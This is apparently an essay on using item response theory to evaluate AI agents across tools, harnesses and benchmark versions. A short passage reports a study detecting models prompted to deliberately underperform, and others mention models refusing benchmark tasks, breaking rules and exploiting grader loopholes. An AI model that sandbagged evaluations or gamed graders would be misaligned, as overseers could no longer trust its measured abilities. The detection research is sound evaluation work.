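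### Tasks that a missing tool makes impossible

A large negative δ makes a task hard, but a model with enough ability is still likely to pass. In the search example, a model with an ability of 4 would have log-odds of 4 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.7 without search and pass 67% of the time. That is plausible if a stronger model is more likely to know the answer already. If the task is to download a file and the environment blocks the network, every model's true probability of passing is zero, which no finite δ can represent.

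Fitting software handles such a task badly. It may return an enormous negative number that depends on when the software stopped, or a value that comes mostly from its starting assumptions. The damage spreads to other terms if the evaluator has left out δ. Suppose a new condition makes 20 of 100 equally difficult tasks impossible and has no other effect:

| Invented numbers | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Apparent shift |
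|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 62% | 50% | −0.5 logits |
| Stronger model | 95% | 76% | −1.8 logits |

The condition did the same thing to both models, but it seems to have hurt the stronger one more than three times as much. An evaluator could easily mistake this for a real κ and conclude that strong models depend more on the network.

The remedy is to multiply the probability by a term for access:

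P = a_jc × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m + γ_c + κ_mc − b_j + δ_jc))

Here a_jc is 0 if the condition makes the task impossible and 1 otherwise. The evaluator sets it from the record of the condition instead of estimating it. Impossible tasks then do not affect the other terms, and the report gives their share separately. Of 100 tasks, 80 were possible, and the weaker model passed 62% of those.

Psychometricians multiply probabilities when a task needs several abilities at once. Huang and colleagues tested this approach on their planning questions, using two abilities and a separate probability for each. They compared it with adding the abilities, which lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. The product predicted held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.325 against 0.353 for the sum (lower is better). The sum was hardly better than a model with a single ability, at 0.357. Their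 study had no missing tools, so it supports the form of the equation only by analogy. The case for a product is even clearer for tool access, because no amount of reasoning makes up for a blocked connection.

Checking the environment directly is a better way to tell whether a task is possible than relying on a run of failures. A model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would fail all of ten independent attempts about 39% of the time. If the benchmark comes with a reference solution, the evaluator can run it with the agent's account and permissions. If it works, the task is possible. If it fails, a different solution might still work, so somebody has to look for one before setting a_jc to zero.

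Permissions can affect different parts of the equation. If they block every way to solve a task, a_jc is zero. A limit on what the agent can read affects some tasks more than others, as in the study by Hua and Lian, so it belongs in δ.

When the environment doesn't enforce a rule, the evaluator can fit one equation to task completion and another to rule-breaking. In the second equation, θ_m describes how reliably a model follows the rules, and a task is difficult if its rule is easy to miss. A model can rank high on one scale and low on the other, as Seed 2.1 Pro did in Zhao and Lin's office tasks.

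### Predicting an untested pair of model and harness

The version with a shared shift has had its largest test on coding agents. The sum of abilities that Ge and colleagues use is the equation θ_m + γ_c − b_j with the harness as the condition. To test it, they hid the results of some agents whose model and harness each appeared in other pairs, and predicted them:

| AUC | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
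|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus harness ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Rasch model fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The last row is roughly the best that any equation of this type could do. Adding the two abilities closed about 80% of the gap between the first and last rows on SWE-bench Verified and almost 90% on Terminal-Bench, a strong result for agents that were not used to fit the equation. This method can't be applied to a new model or a new harness, because neither has an estimated ability to add.

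Ge and colleagues conclude that the two abilities add together, with no extra term for particular pairs of model and harness. Their data don't support this very firmly, because most of the other formulas they tried on SWE-bench Verified predicted held-out results almost equally well. The sum had an AUC of 0.939, as did a version that let some models be more sensitive to the harness. Using only the larger or only the smaller of the two abilities gave 0.937, although these formulas describe quite different ways for a harness to affect results.

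AUC is poorly suited to this question because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If an agent is 0.5 logits better than the sum of its parts, its predicted probability is too low on every task, but the order of the tasks stays the same. The error therefore affects AUC only through comparisons between this agent's results and those of other agents. The order of the tasks alone already gives an AUC of about 0.85, as the first row of the table shows.

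The leaderboards also contain few comparisons that could reveal an unequal effect. On Terminal-Bench, 38 models appear in 112 pairs, or about three harnesses per model, and Ge and colleagues suggest that this may be why using the sum reduces accuracy so little. In the combined data from four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once. If a harness has run with a single model, nobody can tell whether it is good in general or just suits that model. Its estimated ability then includes both its general quality and its fit with that model, and Ge and colleagues found that harnesses seen once with a strong model tended to rank high.

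The choice of pairs may also make the sum look more accurate than it is. Developers submit agents to public leaderboards because the agents work, so a pairing that performed badly may never appear. A prediction that is accurate for submitted agents could be less accurate for a pair that an evaluator picks for other reasons.

### Whether a harness helps every model equally

Crossed experiments give more direct evidence. Starace ran five models in his three harnesses, with three attempts per question and 5,907 completed runs. His analysis gives each question its own baseline, so it is close to the equation above without δ. He compares two versions, one in which each harness has a single shared shift and one that adds κ.

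The shared shift clearly did not fit the data. The test statistic was between 81 and 122, depending on how Starace handled runs interrupted by a software fault. If the shared shift were correct, the statistic would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The test treats repeated attempts at a question as more independent than they probably are. But even if the three attempts always agreed, dividing the lowest statistic by three to correct for this would leave about 27, still well above 15.5.

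The harness affects some models much more than others, by enough to matter in practice. On GAIA's harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with a planner, an actor and a rater, while GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% in the harness that plans first, 23 points below its best harness, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in the same harness. The strongest Claude model gained the most on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

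Some of these numbers depend on how the fault is handled. It affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two harnesses with a planner. The 28-point difference for Opus excludes the affected attempts, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Part of the difference may also come from ReAct's different tools. Neither problem explains the unequal effects, because the test rejected a shared shift in all three versions of the data, and ReAct gave all five models the same tools.

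The results also suggest that an evaluator would need to let the effect of the harness depend on the kind of question, in addition to including κ. Without the affected attempts, Opus's scores differed between harnesses by 28 points on the harder questions and by 3 on the easier ones. A single shift for Opus in each harness would average over this difference between the harder and easier questions.

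Liu and Han found a similar pattern in software repairs with production harnesses. On the large set of easier repairs, they tested whether the difference between each pair of harnesses was the same for four models. They found strong evidence that it varied by model in both comparisons with OpenCode (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but the result for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was unclear (p = 0.06). OpenCode trailed both other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard repairs, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 percentage points, passing 27 tasks in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20.

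That lead nearly disappeared on the easier repairs. Some of it may be luck, although the lead appeared in both runs. Most of the other differences in the study were small.

These findings are compatible with the high AUC that Ge and colleagues report. Most of the variation in their data comes from differences in task difficulty and model ability, which ranges from about −5 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An unequal harness effect of half a logit barely changes the order of predictions over such a range. But it matters a lot to a company that has chosen its model and is deciding between two harnesses, because half a logit can change the success rate by 12 percentage points.

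Adding the abilities is therefore a reasonable way to connect leaderboards or make a first guess about a new pair, but it is a poor way to choose a harness for a particular model. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption could fail as developers train models together with their own harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's runs lost as much as 29 points in another, while the versions without that training varied far less.

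### Starting a test from the predicted ability

An evaluator can start with the sum and refine it by testing the new pair. Ge and colleagues used the predicted ability as the starting point for an adaptive test. After each result, the procedure updates the estimate and picks the task that the agent should pass about half the time, because the result of such a task is the most informative.

They tested this on 30 held-out pairs from SWE-bench Verified. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, its predicted ability differed from the ability estimated from the full benchmark by 0.79 logits on average. A test that picked tasks at random and started without a prediction needed about 10 tasks to be as accurate. By about 40 tasks the methods had converged, because the agent's own results then outweighed the starting point.

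An error of 0.79 logits is the difference between passing 50% and 69% of typical tasks, so the prediction alone is too rough to report as a score. It does little harm as a starting point, even when the abilities aren't additive, because the test estimates one ability for the pair as a whole. With enough tasks, that estimate includes any κ.

The test gives no such protection against δ, because it relies on stored difficulties. In the search example, the model's ability without search is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the procedure chose only tasks that need search, each with a stored difficulty of 0.5, the model would pass 9% of them and the estimate would settle near −1.8. If it chose only tasks that don't need search, the estimate for the same model under the same condition would settle near 0.7.

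## Checking whether tasks keep their difficulty across conditions

An evaluator can reuse stored difficulties under a new condition only if the condition shifts every task's difficulty by about the same amount. A task may become harder or easier than this shift predicts. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and the model equation represents it as δ_jc. Testing for it takes many runs, but pass rates and rankings cannot replace the test.

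### Why pass rates can mislead

A condition that makes every task harder by the same amount lowers pass rates without causing differential item functioning. In an invented example, a new condition lowers a model's log-odds of success by 1 on the first three tasks and has no effect on the fourth.

| Invented numbers | Old condition | New condition | Change | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 88% | 73% | −15 points | 0 |
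| Task 2 | 50% | 27% | −23 points | 0 |
| Task 3 | 12% | 5% | −7 points | 0 |
| Task 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | +1 |

Only task 4 shows differential item functioning, although its pass rate is the only one that stayed the same. It used to be as hard as task 2 and is now one logit easier than task 2. The pass rates of the other three tasks fell by different amounts only because they started at different levels.

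The same effect can make progress look uneven. In *CurveShift* (2026), newer agents seemed to make increasingly large gains on harder tasks, but a general rise in ability reproduced most of this pattern, partly because agents had little room left to improve on easy ones.

Pass rates are even less informative when different test-takers work under each condition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A unified factor-analytic approach to the detection of item and test bias*, studied about 70,000 students who took a 34-question state mathematics test. About 8% had permission to use calculators because of dyscalculia, a condition that makes arithmetic unusually hard. These students averaged 13.4 correct answers, compared with 22.9 for the others. But questions solvable by plain arithmetic were slightly easier for the calculator group than for equally able students without calculators, the opposite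 of what the overall scores alone would suggest.

### The testing procedure

The full test has five steps:

1. Fit the model without δ, giving each agent a separate ability under each condition. These abilities absorb the overall shift and any unusual benefit to one agent, so neither looks like a change in a task.
2. Choose anchor tasks that the change should not affect, such as tasks with only local files when the change is to network access.
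3. Add δ for one task at a time and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.
4. Correct for the number of tasks tested.
5. Remove any flagged tasks from the anchors, refit and test every task again, until the set of anchors stops changing.

The usual comparison in step 3 is a likelihood-ratio test. Suppose equally able agents pass a task in 30 of 50 runs under the old condition and 20 of 50 under the new one, and the condition has no overall effect. Giving the task its own difficulty shift raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, by 2.0. The test statistic is twice that, 4.0. If the task's difficulty had not changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test flags the task.

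Cohen, Kim and Wollack (1996), in *An investigation of the likelihood ratio test*, checked how often this test raises false alarms. The rates were as expected for a model with difficulty and discrimination, but not for models that also included guessing. However, they simulated 250 or 1,000 test-takers, far more than the number of agents in most evaluations.

Another quick check needs only two sets of difficulties and their standard errors. Gonin, Cella and Lloyd (2001), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe dividing each difference in difficulty by its standard error. Suppose a task's difficulty is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3 under one condition, and 1.4 with a standard error of 0.4 under the other. The difference is 1.2 and its standard error is 0.5, so the result is 2.4, which is large enough to merit a closer look. The two sets of difficulties must already share a zero point.

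Step 4 matters because testing 100 unchanged tasks at the 5% level would flag about five of them by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks. Another option is simulation, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used on a safety benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They generated 5,000 artificial sets of results in which no question had changed and recorded the largest test statistic in each set. They then flagged only questions whose statistics in the real data exceeded 95% of those values. This leaves about a 5% chance of any false alarm, provided the simulated data resemble the real data.

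Step 5 is necessary because a changed task among the anchors makes the unchanged ones look different, as in the earlier example of five tasks that lose search. If the evaluator sets the average δ to zero in that example, the test flags all five tasks once it has enough data. If the evaluator first removes the task with the largest δ and refits, the test flags only the task that changed.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ran three rounds of this kind to find questions that favoured particular model families, such as Qwen or Llama. They re-estimated every question in each round, so a removed question could return. This procedure fails if most tasks shift in the same direction, as does setting the median δ to zero.

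### When one ability is not enough

A test can also flag tasks because they measure a second ability. Mazor (1993) explains in *An Investigation of the Effects of Conditioning on Two Ability Estimates* that this can happen when an evaluator matches test-takers on total score but the groups differ in more than one of the abilities that the score reflects.

Stewart and colleagues probably ran into this problem with HarmBench, whose 398 usable questions test whether models refuse harmful requests or reproduce copyrighted text. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Their main test flagged 13 questions when they matched models on one overall score, but only one when they scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright questions separately. The separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers, so the drop does not prove the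 original flags were false.

In agent evaluations, flagged tasks that are mostly of one kind suggest that the tasks measure a second ability. If a new harness is bad at web research but good at editing code, the evaluator may do better to report the two abilities separately than to discard every research task.

### How many runs the test needs

If a change in conditions has no overall effect but lowers the true success rate on one task from 60% to 40%, an evaluator needs about 94 runs of that task under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. With 10 runs under each, the standard error of the difference is 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point drop.

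| Invented case | Runs needed under each condition |
|---|---|
| One task falls from 70% to 30% | 21 |
| One task falls from 60% to 40% | 94 |
| The same fall, with a strict correction for testing 100 tasks | 224 |

Testing all 100 tasks with 224 runs per task under each of two conditions would take 44,800 runs. The runs should come from several models, because a condition can affect one model unusually.

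A task's difficulty may have changed even if the check did not flag it. If agents pass 5 of 10 runs under both conditions, the estimated shift is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.75 to +1.75 logits. To show that the difficulty moved by less than half a logit, an evaluator needs about 123 runs under each condition, even if the two pass rates are identical. A Bayesian evaluator can check the posterior interval in the same way. This is the range that probably contains δ, given the data and the starting assumptions. An interval that excludes zero suggests a change, and one entirely between −0.5 and +0.5 logits suggests that any change is small.

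Lee and colleagues point out that psychometric models are simplifications, so with a large enough sample, a test will almost always reject the assumption of equal difficulty. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a shift in difficulty would matter.

### Pooling tasks that share a tool

Partial pooling makes better use of a few runs per task by pulling each estimate of δ towards the average, as it does for κ. Suppose δ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and a task's success rate falls from 60% to 40%, a shift of −0.81 logits.

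| Invented numbers | Raw estimate | Standard error | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs under each condition | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.19 |
| 100 runs under each condition | −0.81 | 0.29 | −0.61 |

Pooling towards zero works badly if the condition strongly affects one kind of task. When an evaluator removes search, for example, the tasks that need it should have their own average. A search task with few runs then gets an estimate close to that average instead of close to zero.

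The evaluator can also test the group as a whole. Five runs of each of 20 search tasks give 100 runs under each condition, enough to detect an average shift of about 0.8 logits roughly 80% of the time. The chance is a little lower after allowing for uncertainty in the overall shift, which the evaluator estimates from the tasks that don't need search. The evaluator should define the groups from the record of what each task requires, before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, the evaluator could build a group from tasks that failed by chance.

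If a new browser tool makes half of the web tasks easier and half harder, the average δ for the group may be zero even though every task's difficulty changed. The evaluator should therefore estimate both the average δ and how much δ varies within the group.

### Mathematics tests with and without calculators

The closest precedent in education is the introduction of calculators in mathematics tests, which changed the tools but left the questions the same.

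| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Dorans and Lawrence | SAT questions with and without calculators | Some questions tested quite different skills with a calculator |
| Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell | A random half of the students with calculators, the rest without | Some questions became easier, some harder, and some did not change |
| Bridgeman, Cline and Levin | GRE questions with and without calculators | About four points more correct answers on questions likely to be affected |
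| Lee and colleagues | Students with dyscalculia who had calculators and other students without | Arithmetic questions became slightly easier |

*Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell, 1995) has the strongest design of the four. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the changes. The effects appeared in both easy and hard questions, so an evaluator could not have predicted them from difficulty alone. Students who routinely used calculators on classroom tests gained more than others. Agents could show a similar pattern if a developer has trained one model, but not another, to use a particular tool.

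In *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008) identified the questions that a calculator was likely to affect and concluded that most of the others needed no adjustment. Testing groups of tasks that share a required tool follows the same logic.

Some questions can't be adjusted for a change in conditions because they no longer measure the same skill. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, examined questions that become unsuitable for this reason once calculators are allowed. A task that asks an agent to recall a fact has the same problem once the agent can search. Dorans and Lawrence also found that questions used to connect two versions of a test must be given under the same calculator condition.

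The analogy is weaker on the size of the effect, because a student without a calculator can still do the arithmetic by hand, but an agent without network access cannot download a file. A change of four points on the GRE is therefore a poor guide to how much a new tool will change an agent's performance. For example, search helped GPT-5.6 Luna far more than that on recent facts.

Unlike educational testers, evaluators of agents can run the same model on the same task with and without a tool, as many times as their budget allows. But they may have only a dozen models to test, while educational testers had thousands of students.

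### Rankings and scores in new harnesses

Stable rankings don't show that tasks have kept their difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks with 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. It used several methods to select a subset of each benchmark's tasks, then used agents' results on the subset to predict their scores on the whole benchmark.

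He held out different agents from the selection and fitting, then calculated rank correlation and R². Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the real one, and is 1 for a perfect match. R² measures how much of the variation in scores the predictions explain, and is 0 when they are no better than giving every agent the average score.

| Agents held out | Rank correlation | R² |
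|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each newly submitted agent | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents in one harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Predicted scores were much less accurate for an unseen harness, but the predicted ranking of agents remained accurate. On Online Mind2Web, R² for an unseen harness was negative, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The table shows results from the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlation for an unseen harness was 0.87 and R² was 0.50.

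The new harness is probably not the only reason the predictions were worse, because R² was even lower for a random fifth of the agents, whose harnesses were mostly familiar. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only 13 to 38 agents, so small samples probably contributed.

Ndzomga also proposes a simple filter that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts passed, since these separate agents best. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and agents' rankings in an unseen harness still had an average correlation of 0.93 with their rankings on the full benchmarks. It saved about $447 per agent across the six benchmarks with cost data.

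An evaluator can therefore use the filter to rank new agents cheaply once 5 to 10 agents have run the full benchmark (closer to 15 for stable results). The filter does not work on every benchmark. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, fell in the range, so Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results. He also advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

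The filter also cannot show whether task difficulties have changed. If a harness makes one task two logits harder for every model, the more able models are still more likely to pass it, so the expected ranking stays the same. The filter could even hide a change, because it leaves out tasks that nearly every agent used to fail, including any that a new tool has made possible.

A past pass rate also depends on which agents made the attempts. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this point about failure rates in general and uses item response theory to account for the models' ability. A task that half of last year's agents passed may be easy for every agent an evaluator wants to compare now.

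Ndzomga compared how the same agents in the same harness ranked on the selected tasks and on the whole benchmark. He did not test whether models keep their order in another harness. Hardy and colleagues estimated this and found that agreement between harnesses was very low on Online-Mind2Web but reached 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They also estimated an 84% probability that performance on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models.

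Two rankings can correlate highly and still put closely scored agents in a different order. A Kendall correlation of 0.80, which Ndzomga reports for unseen harnesses, means one pair of agents in ten is in the wrong order. Zheng and Yang took pairs of models within one point of each other on five question-answering benchmarks and rescored them on the half of the questions that varied least between model families. The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.90. But on four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the close pairs from different families swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% on random sets of the same size. On the fifth, about the same share swapped places with either set of questions.

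### Difficulties in translated tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found the same contrast between rankings and difficulties when they changed the language of a test. They gave about 100 language models arithmetic word problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then compared the remaining questions with their English versions.

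| | Arithmetic problems | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a significant shift | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Average size of the shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |
| Ranking of new models in another language | 0.949 | 0.877 |

The last row gives the rank correlation when the researchers chose questions by their difficulty in one language and tested models in another. The high figure for arithmetic is weak evidence that difficulties carry over between languages, because even a random set of arithmetic problems gave a correlation of about 0.96 within a single language.

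Swahili had the largest share of general-knowledge questions whose difficulty shifted, at 69%. Even after Dhar and colleagues allowed for a language being harder overall, the difficulty of individual questions had changed by different amounts. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and none used tools, so the percentages may not apply to large agents. But the results show that a question's difficulty can change even when its content stays the same.

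### Checking the fitted model

Adding δ can only improve the fit to the data the evaluator already has, so a better check is to predict results that were not used to fit the model. The evaluator runs a few anchor tasks under a new condition to estimate each agent's ability there, then uses the stored difficulties to predict results on the other tasks. Suppose the predicted pass rate is 60% both for tasks with local files and for tasks that need a download, but the actual rates are 58% and 15%. The stored difficulties are then usable only for the tasks with local files.

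Stewart and colleagues compared how well models with one ability and models with three predicted hidden results. They used log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. The log-loss was 0.258 with three abilities, compared with 0.322 for the best one-ability model. But they hid individual answers at random, and predicting those is easier than predicting a whole condition.

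A single agent can also have an unusual pattern of results. An agent that should pass each of 20 easy tasks 95% of the time has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing six or more. If it does fail that many, the cause might be a broken tool that only the failed tasks need. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to look for models that deliberately underperform. They prompted some models to do badly only on certain categories of question, and their check caught 90% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones.

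The check worked less well when a model did worse on everything, because the model then looked like an ordinary weaker one. Comparing the model's new ability estimate with its earlier one, using 40 questions, caught 84% of those cases. Evaluators of agents should likewise rerun a familiar agent under each condition, since a fault that affects every task equally won't produce an odd pattern of results.

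Running the same condition twice helps check the whole procedure, because any task the procedure flags as having changed in difficulty is a false alarm. Results can differ a lot even between identical runs. Zhang and colleagues, who built ComtradeBench, also ran a Claude Sonnet agent twice on the same 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings, and it passed 11 the first time and 13 the second.

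None of these checks makes up for a narrow set of agents. Models from one developer share training methods, and versions of one model are often nearly identical. If the results of ten such versions on a task have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability, the ten provide about as much information as two independent agents. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if all ten were independent, so they are too small and the test will flag too many tasks.

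To guard against this, Zheng and Yang split the models by publisher, chose questions using one half, and checked the rankings on the other. An evaluator with a dozen agents from three developers can do something similar by leaving out one developer's agents at a time. If a task is flagged only when one developer's agents are included, the condition may have changed how those agents work rather than how hard the task is.

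## Deciding what a model or environment change requires

Models, websites, software libraries and graders keep changing while an evaluator is still using old results. Repeating every run after each change would be expensive. The costs listed on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* total about $80,000 for running 22 agents once through the current form of a 66-task benchmark. An evaluator can respond to a change in four ways, some of them much cheaper than a full rerun.

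| Response | What the evaluator does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Goes on using the old results | Good reason to think the change could not have affected them |
| Regrade | Applies the new grader to the saved output of old runs | Saved output that includes everything the new grader checks |
| Rerun | Runs the agents again under the new condition | Access to the same agents |
| Re-estimate difficulties | Fits the item response model again for the changed tasks | Results on those tasks from several agents of different ability |

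### Why rerunning does not recalibrate a bank

Rerunning an agent produces new results but doesn't update the stored task difficulties. In an invented example, a bank has 20 tasks, all with a difficulty of 0, and a repair to the environment makes ten of them one logit easier. An agent with an ability of 0 now passes 50% of the unchanged tasks and 73% of the repaired ones, or about 62% overall. Using the stored difficulties, the evaluator would estimate the agent's ability at 0.47, even though the agent hasn't changed. More runs would only make this wrong estimate more precise, so the evaluator has to re-estimate the difficulties of the ten repaired tasks.

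This matters when agents attempt different subsets of the task bank, or when the evaluator compares a new ability estimate with an old one. It doesn't affect a leaderboard on which every agent reruns all 20 tasks, because the new pass rates are comparable.

Re-estimating difficulties doesn't always require new runs. After correcting a grader, an evaluator can regrade the saved runs of many agents and refit the difficulties to the corrected results.

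### Terminal-Bench 4.0

The Terminal-Bench team released version 4.0 of its benchmark in August 2026, a month after version 3.0. It made three kinds of change:

- It gave every task a time limit of eight hours and adjusted the processing power and memory, using the method from Anthropic's resource experiment.
- It fixed 19 tasks with faulty instructions, environments or graders. (Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, counts 20.)
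- It removed eight tasks: two that had become too easy, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The team also explained what its three-part version numbers now mean:

| Part of the number that rises | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Rerun | New tasks; changes to instructions, data, tools or resources |
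| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Regrade | A less strict grader, a closed loophole, an adjusted AI judge |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Reuse | Documentation, repairs to unreliable reference solutions, pinning a dependency that used to change |

Pinning software means fixing it at one exact version. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends considering responses to a change from cheapest to most expensive, so the team reruns agents only if reusing or regrading old runs isn't enough.

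Version 4.0 required a rerun, and published scores on both versions are available for six agents with the same model and harness. The older scores come from the Terminal-Bench team's announcement of version 3.0, and the newer ones come from Snorkel AI.

| Agent | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
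| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Fable 5 and Sol were almost level on version 3.0, but Fable 5 led by seven points on version 4.0. The newer scores have margins of about three or four points for variation between runs, so chance could explain most of the small changes, but probably not all of Fable 5's gain. Removing eight tasks can't explain all of it either, because even if Fable 5 had failed every one, its score would have risen only to about 38%. The rest probably came from the new resource limits, the repaired tasks or a different reasoning setting. The announcement of version 3.0 doesn't say which reasoning setting was used.

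The results can't show which of these was responsible, because the team changed the tasks and the resources together. They do show that adding a fixed number of points won't convert a 3.0 score into a 4.0 score. An evaluator with a calibrated bank would have to re-estimate the repaired tasks and check whether the new limits had made some of the others easier.

### Where the version rule can go wrong

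The rule allows an evaluator to reuse old results after pinning a dependency, but this is safe only if the old runs used the version that is now pinned. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had changed because of outside software or services, even though the team had pinned the container images. The agents had internet access, so changes outside the containers could still affect them. Two agents tested months apart on "version 2.0" may therefore have faced different tasks.

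Suppose a library update in March makes a task harder, and in June the team pins the release from before the update. The evaluator can keep results from January, when agents used the same release, but should rerun the task for agents tested in April, because the pin only affects future runs. The logs of old runs often show which version an agent installed.

Terminal-Bench avoided this problem in August by introducing its image pins together with the full rerun, as Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026).

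Regrading also has limits. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved each agent's output and graded it in a separate container, so the team can apply a new grader later if the saved output contains what that grader needs. After closing a loophole, the evaluator should also rerun the tasks on which agents used it, because regrading can't show whether they would have succeeded without it.

In other cases the rule is stricter than a task bank needs. Terminal-Bench treats the removal of tasks as a reason to rerun, but an evaluator can delete those tasks from the old results and recalculate every ability. If the time limit increases, rerunning is safer, even for runs that finished early. Terminal-Bench tells agents how long they have, so a longer limit could change how an agent works from the start.

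### When a new model calls the difficulties into question

A new model normally needs only a new ability estimate. The evaluator runs it on calibrated tasks under the bank's usual condition and leaves the task difficulties unchanged. *RIDE* (2025) offers some support for this. It used 35 language models to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions, then added two weaker models and repeated the estimation. The order of the difficulties hardly changed (rank correlation 1.00), but this is a weak test because 35 of the 37 models were the same in both fits.

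In some cases a new model does give the evaluator a reason to check the difficulties:

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked solution | Newer models pass the task far more often than their other results predict | Replace the task |
| Saturation | Every current model always passes | Stop using the task to compare strong models |
| Refusals | One developer's models decline a task that equally able models attempt | Report refusals separately, or remove the task |
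| New solution strategy | Strong models start solving a whole group of tasks in a different way | Read the transcripts, then re-estimate the group or close the shortcut |
| Training with a particular harness | The model does much better in that harness than in others | Test it in a second harness, and check whether the advantage is limited to certain tasks |

Terminal-Bench calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation, from every family, solves it in five out of five attempts. Such a task no longer separates those models, but its difficulty may still be right for weaker ones. It can also help detect a broken environment, which is the likely cause if an agent that has always passed the task starts to fail.

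A refusal provides little evidence about ability, so it shouldn't make a task look harder for everyone. This problem can be common, as in version 4.0, where most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceeded the maximum length.

Training with a particular harness is the least likely of the five to make the bank unusable. If the model is better at every task in its own harness, κ accounts for the advantage and the difficulties remain valid.

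### Stable averages and changes on single tasks

A new model can have nearly the same average score as its predecessor while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with two pairs of small models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3). Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times.

Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index is the change in a score divided by the typical change measurement error would produce. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli treated each question like a patient and its success rate over ten attempts like the patient's score.

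Qwen's average rose by only 2.8 points from one version to the next, but the model got reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. For at least half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or more. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points, with gains and losses again nearly balanced. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, which can't be seen from the averages.

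The index probably counts too many changes as reliable. Cacioli used one value of measurement error for all questions, and that value is small because on many questions the models were right every time or wrong every time. A change of two answers out of ten therefore counts as reliable. But if a model's true success rate on a question stays at 50%, two sets of ten attempts will differ by at least that much about half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Qwen's changes of nine answers out of ten.

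The questions that became easier or harder for Llama were mostly different from those that did for Qwen (the correlation was 0.11). This suggests that each update changed the model's own strengths rather than the general difficulty of the questions, so an evaluator would have little reason to re-estimate the difficulties. But a law firm using the model needs to know how well the model answers legal questions, as well as its overall ability.

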